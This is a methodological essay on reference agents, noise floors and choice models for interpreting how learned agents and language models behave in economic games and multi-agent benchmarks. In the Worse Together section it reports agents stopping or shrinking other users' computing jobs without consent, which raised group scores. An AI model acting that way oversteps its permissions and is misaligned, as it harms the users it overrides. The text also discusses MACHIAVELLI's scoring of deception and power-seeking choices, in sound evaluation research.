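The noise floor describes an agent with no relevant disposition. It does not measure how much the learned agent's own answers vary when the experimenter repeats the test. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model may give the same answer 100 times. The answers then don't vary between reruns, but they amount to one observation, and an agent choosing by coin toss would match a single binary choice half the time.

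Rerunning one prompt also doesn't show how a model would respond to a different wording. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) addressed this by writing ten neutral versions of the instructions for a dictator game and running each ten times at a temperature of 1. They tested eight models and also varied the amount, the currency and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". With only one of those words, a hundred runs would have given a precise estimate of the response to that word but would not have shown the difference.

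### The problem of the even split

The dictator game shows most clearly why an average isn't enough. A uniform chooser that gives any whole number from 0 to 100 points gives 50 on average. So do an agent that always splits equally and one that tosses a coin to decide whether to give everything or nothing. Running more trials doesn't separate their averages, because the expected value is 50 for all three.

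The spread of the gifts distinguishes these agents. The standard deviation is about 29 points for the uniform chooser, 0 for the equal-splitter and 50 for the agent that gives all or nothing. Even a few answers can be enough, since a uniform chooser gives between 45 and 55 points three times in a row only about once in 800 attempts.

Einwiller and colleagues found that most of their models centred on an even split, whereas people give away about 28 per cent on average. DeepSeek's V3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku hardly deviated from half in any setting, which rules out uniform random choice. Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 mini were much more erratic, so we can infer less from their typical gift of half. But they weren't choosing uniformly either, because they tended to deviate by giving more than half, and Gemini's gifts grew with the amount at stake.

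An average can describe a choice that a model hardly ever makes. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and found that several made offers that clustered near zero and near half. Much of this split came from the prompt. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 per cent when asked to advise the dictator, 16 per cent when addressed directly as a participant, and 44 per cent when told in a third-person description to play the dictator. The average of these three figures is 20 per cent, which matches none of them.

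A narrow spread around half excludes the uniform chooser, but it doesn't establish a concern for fairness. A program that returns the midpoint of whatever range it receives would also give exactly 50 every time. Cook and colleagues included a check on this, the pie game, in which the other player chooses which of the two portions to take. A selfish divider should split evenly, because the other player will take the larger portion. Google's Gemma 3 offered about half in the pie game and nothing in the dictator game, so it responded to the difference in the rules. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, offered about half in both, as would either an equal-splitter or the midpoint program. Doubling the value of each point given would distinguish these two, because an agent that equalises payoffs would then give 33⅓ of its 100 points, while the midpoint program would still give 50.

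Consistency is weak evidence for the same reason. The average share a uniform chooser offers doesn't depend on the size of the pot. Neither did the share the models offered, which is partly why Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent. They also fitted a choice model that allows for random variation and found that this variation was small, which does count against a uniform chooser.

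When economists test whether someone's purchases fit a stable set of preferences, a standard way to check the test's power is to simulate shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets and count how many fail. Stephen Bronars proposed this method in 1987. Take the three dictator games from the previous section, in which a gift of 1 point arrives as 1, 2 or half a point. Choices fail the test if no objective that values more points for either player could produce them. In these games, that happens only if the agent keeps everything when gifts arrive at a higher rate but gives something when they arrive at a lower one. A uniform chooser fails in about 2 per cent of runs, so a learned agent that passes has done no better than 98 per cent of random choosers. Dictator games with different endowments, arranged so that each offers some combinations of payoffs that the others don't, would make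 a stricter test.

### Informed coin-tossers and shared capacity

In some games, choosing at random is a sensible strategy. Suppose *N* agents decide independently in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity *C*, and the system overloads if more than *C* of them request it. If the agents all reason the same way from the same information, they will all request a unit or all hold back. An informed coin-tosser requests with probability *C*/*N*, so that expected demand equals capacity.

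With three agents and one unit, each informed coin-tosser requests the unit with probability 1/3. The chance that no agent requests it is 8/27, and the chance that exactly one does is 12/27, so the chance of an overload is 7/27, or 25.9 per cent. Three agents tossing fair coins overload the system in 50 per cent of rounds. A group with an overload rate of 40 per cent therefore does better than uniform random choice and worse than informed random choice.

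*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares groups of language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the informed coin-tosser, in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. With four agents and two units, each informed coin-tosser requests half the time, and a group of them overloads in 31.25 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models such as GPT-3.5 overloaded in 53.8 per cent of rounds, and groups of larger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 72.5 per cent. The runs also differed in the personalities assigned in the prompts and in how the experimenters added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap.

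The personalities had large effects. With three agents and one unit, groups of larger models with an optimistic personality overloaded in 89 per cent of rounds, and groups with a cautious one in 25.0 per cent. The cautious groups' rate is only 0.9 percentage points below the informed coin-tosser's 25.9 per cent. That difference is well within the noise, because Mori and Johnson calculate that the coin-tosser's count of overloads over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 4.4. They also warn against treating their 154 agents as independent observations, because the three or four agents in a run influenced one another.

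The agents overloaded more often than informed coin-tossers, but this doesn't show that they are selfish or incompetent. The prompts told them to maximise their own points. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was enough capacity or for holding back during an overload, and lost a point otherwise. If four agents all request with the same probability under these rules, that probability must be about 0.65 for none of them to have a reason to change. They then overload in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded in 53.8 per cent of rounds, close to the rate for such self-interested players, and the larger models in 72.5 per cent, well above it.

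A low overload rate can also come from asking for too little. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared informed coin-tossers with groups of seven agents built on small, older language models such as GPT-2. The coin-tossers overloaded least when capacity was three units or fewer. With four or more, groups that adapted to their results did better, and their overload rate fell almost to zero as capacity became plentiful. Informed coin-tossers can't match that, because they request more as capacity grows. They overload in 32 per cent of rounds with two units and 36 per cent with five. In Johnson's most elaborate group, demand stayed at about three or four units however much was available, so the group avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

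Counting completed work avoids this problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), language-model agents sent jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one round to complete it. One server had room for six jobs and the other for two. A shared record showed that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. When the instructions also explained how it could recover, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the larger server in all 24 trials, so they completed only six jobs per trial. Nine independent random choosers that pick the larger server three times out of four would complete 7.4 jobs on average.

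In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents numbers without explaining what to do with them. With agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs than groups whose members had identical numbers, although each server's overall share of requests was about the same. A random chooser that matches how often each agent picks each server therefore doesn't reproduce the group's result, which also depends on whether the agents make the same choice at the same time.

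### Harm relative to a random player

Random players are also useful in environments too large for exact calculation. Melting Pot includes a random agent, and so does MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. Its labels mark choices that involve, for example, deception, killing, theft or a gain in power. The benchmark adds these up over a playthrough and expresses the total as a percentage of a random player's average over 1,000 playthroughs. The random player therefore scores 100, and an agent that scores 150 does 50% more harm.

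Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used this scoring in ten of the games:

| Player | Ethical violations (random = 100) | Share of available game points |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100 | 12.0% |
| Agent trained to win points | 162 | 29.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 104 | 12.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 97 | 12.4% |

Mujtaba and colleagues observe that the language model did less harm than the agent trained to win points. But the random player also did less harm than that agent, and the language model scored close to the random player on both game points and violations. The simplest explanation is that the language model had little control over how the games went, so its score of 104 is poor evidence of moderately ethical tendencies.

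The ethical prompt lowered the score by 7 points to 97, just below the random player's 100. Each agent played each game only ten times, and we can't tell whether 97 differs from 100 without the range of the random player's scores over ten playthroughs. Scores for individual kinds of harm vary more. LLaMA 2 without the ethical prompt scored 81 for killing and 111 for trespassing. The games have few labelled examples of either, so a few events can change these scores a lot.

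The amount of harm behind a score of 100 also depends on the options a game offers. The number of options varies from scene to scene, which *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) mentions as a complication in its use of MACHIAVELLI. If one option is harmful, a random player picks it half the time from a list of two and a fifth of the time from a list of five. An agent that does a fixed amount of harm therefore gets a lower score in a game where a larger share of the options is harmful. The order of the options may matter too. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tested an automated detector of misaligned choices on the benchmark, lists position bias among the limits on detection there. A player that always takes the first option would be a useful second reference. Because violations accumulate over a playthrough, an agent can also lower its score by ending the game early.

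### When nobody can benefit

A random chooser ignores the rules of the game, but an agent can respond to them systematically and still give for reasons unrelated to the recipient. To measure how much it gives for such reasons, we can replace its partners with ones that can't benefit, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin did. The amount it still gives is a second kind of floor.

Houser and Kurzban did this with 52 students in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*. Twenty of them played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid the player one cent per token, and a group account, which paid half a cent per token to each of the four members. The other 32 each played with three players they knew were computers. Before each decision, the experimenters told them how much the computers would contribute in that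 round and that they could not change this amount. The computers' total was three-quarters of what the four members of a human group had contributed on average in the same round, so each computer gave about as much as a typical person.

The students contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when they played with people and 28.6 per cent when they played with computers. If misunderstanding was equally common in both conditions, it accounts for 54 per cent of the contributions in the human groups. Contributions to computers, which set the noise floor, fell from 46 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last, while contributions to people fell from 62 to 51 per cent. The gap that might reflect concern for other people widened from 16 percentage points to 37. An experimenter who measured the floor only in the first round would have greatly underestimated the gap in the last.

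Subtracting the floor requires the two games to be equally confusing. Houser and Kurzban thought theirs might not be, because knowing the computers' contributions in advance could have made the incentives clearer, in which case the control underestimates confusion. Burton-Chellew and Guérin mention the broader objection that a game with computers may be a different game. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, in a 2008 comment on *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, tried another control, withholding the information participants needed to understand the game. Learning without that information explained 41 per cent of how contributions changed over time, whereas Houser and Kurzban had attributed the entire decline to falling confusion.

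The same control can test whether an agent's responses to its partners are social. Many people contribute more when the rest of their group does. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) found that people divide into the same behavioural types when they play with computers, so this pattern may not come from a sense of fairness. A learned agent that matches its partners' contributions might do the same with partners that can't benefit.

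A simple control for language models is to test first whether the model maximises its own payoff when nobody else is involved. In one such experiment, several OpenAI models chose their own payoff, in tokens for OpenAI's services, from a range before playing a dictator game. Only the most advanced model picked the maximum in most trials (92 per cent), so its gifts in the dictator game probably didn't result from an inability to find the highest payoff. It was also the most generous model in that game, sharing about as much as people do with one another, and it gave much less to the experimenter or a charity than to another AI agent. The other models' gifts are harder to interpret, because these models often failed to take the maximum even when no one else stood to gain.

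Passing this test doesn't prove that a model has understood the dictator game. In the version that Cook and colleagues used, the recipient could reject an offer, but the dictator then kept the whole pot. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent by noting that offers of 40 to 50 per cent are commonly accepted. That is a reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing, but not in this one. Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing and wrote that it was betting on the recipient to accept, an explanation that also fits the ultimatum game rather than this one.

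A closer control would keep the wording of the dictator game and change only what happens to the gift, such as by stating that the points disappear. If a model that gives 40 points to a recipient also gives up 40 when they disappear, its original gift is no evidence of concern for the recipient. If it keeps everything when the points would disappear, its original gift depended on someone receiving them.

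## Scaling a score between reference agents

An experimenter who has scores for two reference agents can express the learned agent's score as a position between them. The usual formula is

normalised score = (*x* − low reference) / (high reference − low reference),

where *x* is the learned agent's raw score. An agent that matches the low reference gets 0, and one that matches the high reference gets 1.

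In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with tit-for-tat, a coin-tosser earns an average of 4 points in the first round, when the partner always cooperates, and 2.25 in each of the other nine, for a total of 24.25. The payoff maximiser earns 32. A learned agent that earns 30 points therefore has a normalised score of (30 − 24.25) / (32 − 24.25) = 0.74. The same agent scores 0.89 if the experimenter instead uses the constant defector's 14 points as the low reference, so a normalised score means little unless the experimenter names both references.

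With the coin-tosser at 0, an agent that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five earns 24 points and scores almost exactly 0, although its play is not random. A score near 0 shows only that the agent earned about as much as random choice would have. The constant defector scores −1.32. Scores this far below 0 usually come from a consistent strategy that earns few points with this partner.

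If an agent scores above 1, the high reference was not the best possible agent. Suppose the experimenter trains a payoff maximiser as the high reference, but it never learns to defect in the last round and so earns only 30 points. A learned agent that earns the full 32 then scores 1.35.

A score of 0.5 is the easiest to misread. On this scale it means the agent earned 28.1 points, halfway between two earnings totals, not that it is half selfish. The constant cooperator scores 0.74 here because cooperating with tit-for-tat earns many points. To place an agent between selfish and altruistic, the experimenter needs a score on which selfish and altruistic reference agents differ widely. One candidate is the earnings of a partner that always cooperates. Over ten rounds, that partner earns 0 points with a payoff maximiser and 30 with a pure altruist. Even on this scale, a score of 0.5 doesn't correspond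 to an altruism weight of 0.5. An agent with a weight above 0.4 always cooperates and one with a lower weight never does, so an agent with a score in the middle is following some other rule or choosing erratically.

### References that lie close together

All three scores in the formula have sampling errors, and the formula divides those errors by the gap between the references. If each score has a standard error of *s*, the standard error of a normalised score *z* is roughly

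*s* × √(1 + *z*² + (1 − *z*)²) / (high reference − low reference).

Suppose *s* is 1 point. In one game, the references score 10 and 50 and the learned agent scores 40. In another, the references score 40 and 44 and the learned agent scores 43. The normalised score is 0.75 in both games, but its 95 per cent range is about 0.69 to 0.81 in the first and about 0.11 to 1.39 in the second. In the second game, the learned agent could therefore be close to either reference or well above the high one.

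With an even smaller gap, the formula can reverse the scale, so that agents with higher raw scores get lower normalised scores. This happens when the measured gap is negative. If the true gap is 1 point and the standard error of the measured gap is 1.4 points, that occurs in about 24 per cent of experiments.

Averaging over many games can hide the problem. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 in each of nine games. In a tenth, the references differ by 0.2 points and the agent beats the low one by 2 points, which gives it a normalised score of 10. Its average over the ten games is 1.45, and a reader would conclude that it generally outperforms the high reference. Simple reference agents take little compute, so an experimenter can run them many more times than the learned agent to reduce the error in their scores. If the gap between the references is still only a few times its own error, results for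 that game are better reported in raw points.

### Melting Pot

The best-documented case of this scaling is Melting Pot, a suite of more than 50 game worlds and more than 250 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) lets learned agents train in a world for any length of time, but only with one another. A test scenario then puts them among background players that were absent from training. The raw score is the average reward per learned agent, excluding the background players' rewards.

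The low reference is an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random. The high reference is an exploiter, an agent that trains for its own reward directly on the test scenario. It trains for a billion steps, as many as the learned agents do, but it practises with the players it will meet in the test. Agapiou and colleagues intended the two references as rough lower and upper bounds.

The published scores, however, give 0 to the worst of all the agents in each scenario and 1 to the best. These are often the random agent and the exploiter, but not always, so a new entrant can change everyone else's score. Suppose the random agent earns 10 points, a learned agent 20 and the exploiter 30, so that the learned agent gets 0.5. If someone adds an agent that earns −10, the learned agent's score rises to 0.75, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

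Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. These include one in Clean Up, where players have to clean a river before apples will grow, four in versions of Collaborative Cooking, where players prepare meals in a shared kitchen, and five in a repeated game based on rock-paper-scissors. For those last five, the researchers trained a new exploiter with a different learning algorithm, and it did well, which showed that the scenarios were winnable and the first exploiter had failed to learn how to win them. In the other 11, a learned agent can score close to 1 just by outperforming other agents that did poorly. Agapiou and colleagues warn that the published scores look artificially high in such cases.

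In another Collaborative Cooking scenario, the random agent beat every other agent. The background players were competent cooks, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the learned agents interfered with them. Because the best agent gets a score of 1, the random agent sets the top of the scale in this scenario. An evaluator who saw only the scores might credit the highest-ranked agent with good teamwork, although it did not react to its partners.

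Coins shows the opposite failure. Two players collect coins of two colours. Each gets a point for any coin they take, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. If both players take everything, their totals end up around zero, and if both leave the other's coins alone, they earn large positive totals. The random agent got a large negative total, far below any other agent's. Suppose the random agent earns −100, the exploiter 20 and a learned agent that takes every coin 0. The learned agent's normalised score is then 100/120, or 0.83. Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate in Coins, despite their high scores. If the low reference had been a pair of agents that take every coin, the same learned agent would have scored about 0.

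In Coins, one reference agent was bad and the other was good, as designed. But the distance between them mostly measured whether an agent could play at all, and cooperation accounted for only a small part of the scale at the upper end.

### Selfish and prosocial training

Agapiou and colleagues also trained prosocial versions of their agents, which shared rewards during training and so approximate the total-payoff maximiser. These versions scored lower overall than those trained for their own reward. One explanation is that an agent with a shared reward has difficulty telling which of its actions helped, and may learn to do nothing while others earn points.

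The prosocial agents did better in some worlds. In Clean Up, only they learned to play significantly better than random. They also had the best results in two worlds where players harvest a shared resource, and in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a game in which players benefit from cooperating only if the others cooperate too. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that to do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to the circumstances.

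The score counts only the learned agents' own rewards, so an agent can raise it by helping its fellow learners, by exploiting the background players or simply by moving around more competently. A high score is therefore not evidence of either disposition. Training details also affect the score. The simplest of the three algorithms rose from last place in the first edition of Melting Pot to first place in the second, and Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was an added component that rescales rewards during learning. They recommend measuring the background players' rewards as a secondary score, which would show whether the learned agents did well at those players' expense.

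### The Concordia contest

Other researchers have since built a contest on Melting Pot, and Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language models in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Twenty-five teams entered their contest in late 2024, submitting agents for text-based situations such as haggling over fruit, persuading colleagues to strike or negotiating an alliance between two villages. Every team used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and supplied only the code around it. That code could, for instance, give the model a memory or prompt it to predict what others would do.

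Smith and colleagues scaled each score between the lowest and highest values theoretically possible in the scenario. A weak exploiter or an unlucky random agent therefore cannot distort the scale, as it can in Melting Pot, and a new entrant cannot shift it. The average scaled score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, and they conclude that there is considerable room for progress.

It is less clear how much of that room any agent could use. Against a constant defector in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, even a perfect player would score only 0.2 on this scale (10 of 50 points). The contest included some populations of uncooperative partners, and average scores varied greatly between scenarios, approaching 0.9 in one of them. A payoff maximiser that knew its partners would show what was achievable in each scenario, but the published ranking doesn't include one. It doesn't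 include an agent that chooses at random either, so we can't tell how far 0.426 is above chance. The small standard error doesn't answer these questions, because it only describes how precisely the contest measured the average.

The ranking does include one fixed point, an agent called "rational agent". In a statistical model that allowed for differences between scenarios, only five entries did significantly better than this baseline. Most did about as well or significantly worse. The best entries stood out from it mainly for their estimated ability to persuade.

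Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the rational agent's decision rule. "Rational" might mean the payoff maximiser, but it could also describe a language model told to reason carefully about its options. The agent came 16th out of 26 in the appendix's main ranking, which uses Elo ratings, a chess method for calculating players' strength from wins and losses. In the final, against the five leading entries, it came fifth of six by Elo rating and last by three other methods. These results show how strong it was against those opponents, but not what it was trying to maximise, so an agent that beat it might have been more cooperative, more selfish or just better organised.

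The partners also affected the ranking. The entry with the highest Elo rating in the main phase had the lowest in the final, where the strongest entries played one another. The winner of the final had been fourth in the main phase.

### One agent for all users

A reference agent can also be the same model in a different arrangement. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents that shared a resource while each served a different user. It compared them with a single agent, the coordinator, that served all the users at once.

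In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues could calculate the best possible allocation exactly, and scored each group by the value of its completed jobs as a percentage of that optimum. Two of the models, averaged over the scenarios, scored as follows:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
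| Separate agents that can't send messages | 7% | 2% |
| Separate agents that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |

The Opus team with messages did two and a half times as well as the Sonnet team when measured against the optimum. If we instead set each model's silent team at 0 and its coordinator at 1, the Opus team scores 0.40 and the Sonnet team 0.33. Much of the difference between the models was therefore already present when a single agent did everything, so it is weak evidence that Opus is better at working in a team. The optimum is the more useful reference for measuring how much work gets done, and the coordinator is more useful for measuring how much is lost by dividing the work between agents.

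A team can score above the coordinator's 1. In another environment, agents book urgent patients into a clinic whose calendar is already full, so each urgent booking means moving a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues counted a success if the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases and their coordinator in 84.3 per cent. When the researchers told the team agents to book a visit the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3 per cent. With the original team at 0 and the coordinator at 1, the instructed team scores 1.80. The corresponding score for Sonnet 5 is 2.98. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved too, so these scores partly reflect the difference in instructions.

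The clinic also gives a real example of references that are too close together. In the runs that both completed, Opus 5 teams that could not send messages succeeded in 81.0 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent for teams that could. If the silent team is the low reference and the coordinator is the high one, the references are only about 3.3 percentage points apart, and the team with messages scores roughly −3.5. Lowering the coordinator's success rate from 84.3 to 82.3 per cent would change that score to about −9. The raw difference of 11.5 points between the two teams, with a 95 per cent range of 9 to 14, is much more informative.

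A team can fall short of the coordinator for reasons other than selfishness. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent to 10 per cent, and an inactive agent takes nothing from the others. The coordinator also sees every user's request, while separate agents know about each other's requests only if they share them.

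Agents can even get a higher group score while showing less consideration for others. In the same environment, agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or scaled down other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Sonnet 5, one of the tested models, judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. But if the counts are roughly right, an evaluator who wanted to know whether agents respect other users' wishes would have to count these actions directly, because the group score is usually higher when they occur.

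### Testing a questionnaire with reference agents

Running reference agents through an instrument can expose its weaknesses before anyone uses it to judge a learned agent. A good example is the slider, a short test of social value orientation that Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). Each of its six main items offers nine ways to allocate points between the respondent and another person. The options run in even steps, apart from rounding, between these two ends (the respondent's points come first):

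| Item | Left end | Right end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 |
| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 |
| 5 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 |

The experimenter averages the respondent's points and the other person's points over the six items, subtracts 50 from both averages, and converts them into an angle:

angle = arctan((other's average − 50) / (own average − 50)).

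Respondents above 57.15° count as altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualist, and those below −12.04° as competitive.

The pure altruist picks the left end in items 1, 3 and 4 and the right end in the others. It keeps an average of 70 points and gives an average of 86.7, so its angle is arctan(36.7 / 20), or 61.4°. The same calculation gives the positions of the other agents:

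| Agent | Own average | Other's average | Angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 70 | 86.7 | 61.4° | altruistic |
| Total-payoff maximiser | 75.8 to 84.2 | 75.8 to 84.2 | 37.1° to 52.9° | prosocial |
| Payoff equaliser | 82.2 | 74.7 | 37.5° | prosocial |
| Payoff maximiser | 92.5 | 44.2 to 55.8 | −7.8° to 7.8° | individualist |
| Competitor | 90 | 38.3 | −16.3° | competitive |
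| Always the left end | 78.3 | 66.7 | 30.5° | prosocial |
| Always the right end | 81.7 | 58.3 | 14.7° | individualist |
| Uniform random chooser (average) | 80 | 62.5 | 22.6° | prosocial |

The ranges come from ties. In item 1 the payoff maximiser gets 85 points whatever it chooses, so its angle depends on whether its tie-breaking rule favours the other person. The total-payoff maximiser has the same problem in item 5, where every option adds up to 150.

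The slider places the deliberate agents sensibly because the category boundaries lie halfway between their scores. For example, the boundary of 22.45° is the midpoint between the payoff maximiser's highest angle, 7.8°, and the total-payoff maximiser's lowest, 37.1°.

The random chooser's average angle falls almost exactly on the boundary between "individualist" and "prosocial". Its angle varies between runs of six items with a standard deviation of about 13°, so the test would label about half of its runs "individualist" and half "prosocial". Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, because the average settles at 22.6°, just inside the prosocial category. A program that always picks the middle option gets the same angle in a single run.

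Position bias can also produce a prosocial or an individualist label. A language model that always chose the first option would have an angle of 30.5° (prosocial), or 14.7° (individualist) if the options were listed in reverse order. An evaluator should therefore check the six answers behind a moderately prosocial angle before taking it as evidence of concern for others.

The angle is also easy to confuse with the weight an agent gives to others. Faulkner and colleagues used 90° to describe the objective of characters that care only about the others' payoffs, but answers on the slider can only produce angles from −16.3° to 61.4°. The random chooser is almost exactly at the midpoint of this range, so its normalised score between the competitor and the pure altruist would be 0.50.

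Within that range, the angle changes in jumps. An agent that follows its objective exactly gets 7.8° with an altruism weight of 0.28 and 37.1° with a weight of 0.31. The two objectives are nearly the same, but the angles fall in different categories. An agent with a weight of 0.71 gets 61.4°, the same as a pure altruist.

The six items also can't distinguish an agent that wants equal payoffs from one that wants a high total, because the equaliser's angle of 37.5° lies within the total-payoff maximiser's range. Murphy and colleagues provide nine more items to distinguish the two.

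Answers to individual items can show that an agent's angle is misleading. In item 2, moving to the right gives both people more points, so every agent with an altruism weight between 0 and 1 chooses the right end. The competitor, whose only objective is to be ahead, chooses the left end. A uniform random chooser picks the right end with probability 1/9. If a learned agent has an angle of 25° but chooses somewhere in the middle of item 2, its answers don't fit any of the selfish or altruistic objectives, and the label "prosocial" is probably uninformative.

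## Separating selfishness, altruism and noise with a choice model

An agent may score halfway between a payoff maximiser and a pure altruist because it gives some weight to the other player's payoff, or because it often fails to pick the option it values most. One score can't distinguish these explanations because it depends on both what the agent values and how reliably it acts on those values. A choice model gives each of these its own parameter, and the experimenter can then look for games in which the two parameters have different effects.

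### The logit model

In the logit model, which economists often use for this purpose, the probability that an agent cooperates is

1 / (1 + exp(−λ × [value of cooperating − value of defecting])).

The value of each option comes from the agent's objective, which gives the others' payoffs the altruism weight α. The choice precision λ describes how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. If both options have the same value, the agent cooperates half the time. If cooperating is worth 1 point more, it cooperates 62 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5, 88 per cent at λ = 2 and 99 per cent at λ = 5. The agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, because a larger difference in value has the same effect as a larger λ.

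The random chooser has a λ of 0, and its α is undefined because values don't affect its choices. The payoff maximiser and the pure altruist both have a very large λ and are at opposite ends of the α scale. Most learned agents will lie between these three.

λ depends on the payoff unit. If an experimenter multiplies all payoffs by 10 and the agent's λ per point stays at 0.5, the agent chooses as reliably as one with a λ of 5 did in the original game. λ values from two experiments are therefore comparable only if both use the same unit.

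### Three agents with the same average

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and gives its partner 3 more, so the difference in value between cooperating and defecting is 3α − 2(1 − α), or 5α − 2. With a defector, it gives up 1 point and gives its partner 4 more, so the difference is 5α − 1. If the partner decides by tossing a coin and the agent moves without knowing the result, the difference is the average of the two, 5α − 1.5.

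For an agent with an α of 0.3, that average is zero, so the agent cooperates 50 per cent of the time at any λ. Even an agent that follows its objective almost perfectly would look like a random chooser here.

The agents become distinguishable if the experimenter tells them the partner's move in advance and records the two cases separately. The table adds a reciprocator, which tends to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors:

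| Agent | Cooperates with known defectors | Cooperates with known cooperators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| α = 0.3, λ = 2 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| Reciprocator | 27% | 73% | 50% |
| α = 0 (selfish), λ = 2 | 12% | 2% | 7% |
| α = 1 (altruistic), λ = 2 | >99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

No value of α describes the reciprocator. For any α, cooperating is worth 1 point more with a defector than with a cooperator, so the model never predicts more cooperation with cooperators. If the model were fitted to the reciprocator's choices, the best fit would be λ = 0. This would classify the reciprocator as a random chooser, even though it responds to its partner as strongly as the agent with an α of 0.3.

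### Choosing games that separate the two

The model is easier to work with in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. For any decision in which the agent can pay a cost to benefit others,

log-odds = λ × [α × benefit − (1 − α) × cost].

Raising the benefit by 1 point raises the log-odds by λα, and raising the cost by 1 point lowers them by λ(1 − α). The sizes of the two effects add up to λ, and the benefit's share of that total is α. An experimenter can therefore find both parameters by varying the cost and the benefit separately.

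Two decisions are enough to estimate α and λ if their ratios of cost to benefit differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, playing against a known cooperator and playing against a known defector are two such decisions. If an agent cooperates 27 per cent of the time with cooperators and 73 per cent of the time with defectors, its log-odds of cooperating are −1 and +1. The difference between them equals λ, so λ is 2. The log-odds with cooperators are λ(5α − 2), so 2(5α − 2) = −1 and α is 0.3.

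The same calculation gives the reciprocator a λ of −2, as if it reliably preferred what it values less. Changing the partner's move changes the payoffs, but it also gives the agent a reason to reward or punish the partner. It is safer to estimate α and λ from decisions in which the other player does nothing, such as whether to give away one point in a dictator game. An agent with an α of 0.3 and a λ of 2 gives the point 31 per cent of the time if the other player receives 1 point and 45 per cent if the other player receives 2. From these two rates, the experimenter can recover both parameters and predict the 73 and 27 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the agent then shows the reverse pattern in that game, this is evidence of reciprocity.

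Multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not help to find α, because the ratio of cost to benefit stays the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10 for three older language models. GPT-4o defected more when the stakes were low and Mistral Large when they were high, while Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear relationship. The logit model can fit the first two results if GPT-4o leans towards cooperation and Mistral Large towards defection, because low stakes move every agent towards a 50 per cent defection rate.

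### What the model can't recover

The number of trials needed depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent with an α of 0.3 and a λ of 2 plays 20 independent rounds with known defectors and 20 with known cooperators, the 95 per cent range is roughly 0.6 to 3.4 for λ and 0.23 to 0.37 for α. If an agent's λ is close to 0, no realistic number of trials will give a useful estimate of α, because the agent's values hardly affect its choices.

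A perfectly consistent agent causes the opposite difficulty. If it cooperates every time with both kinds of partner, its α could be anything above 0.4. To narrow the range, the experimenter has to increase what the agent gives up by cooperating until it sometimes refuses.

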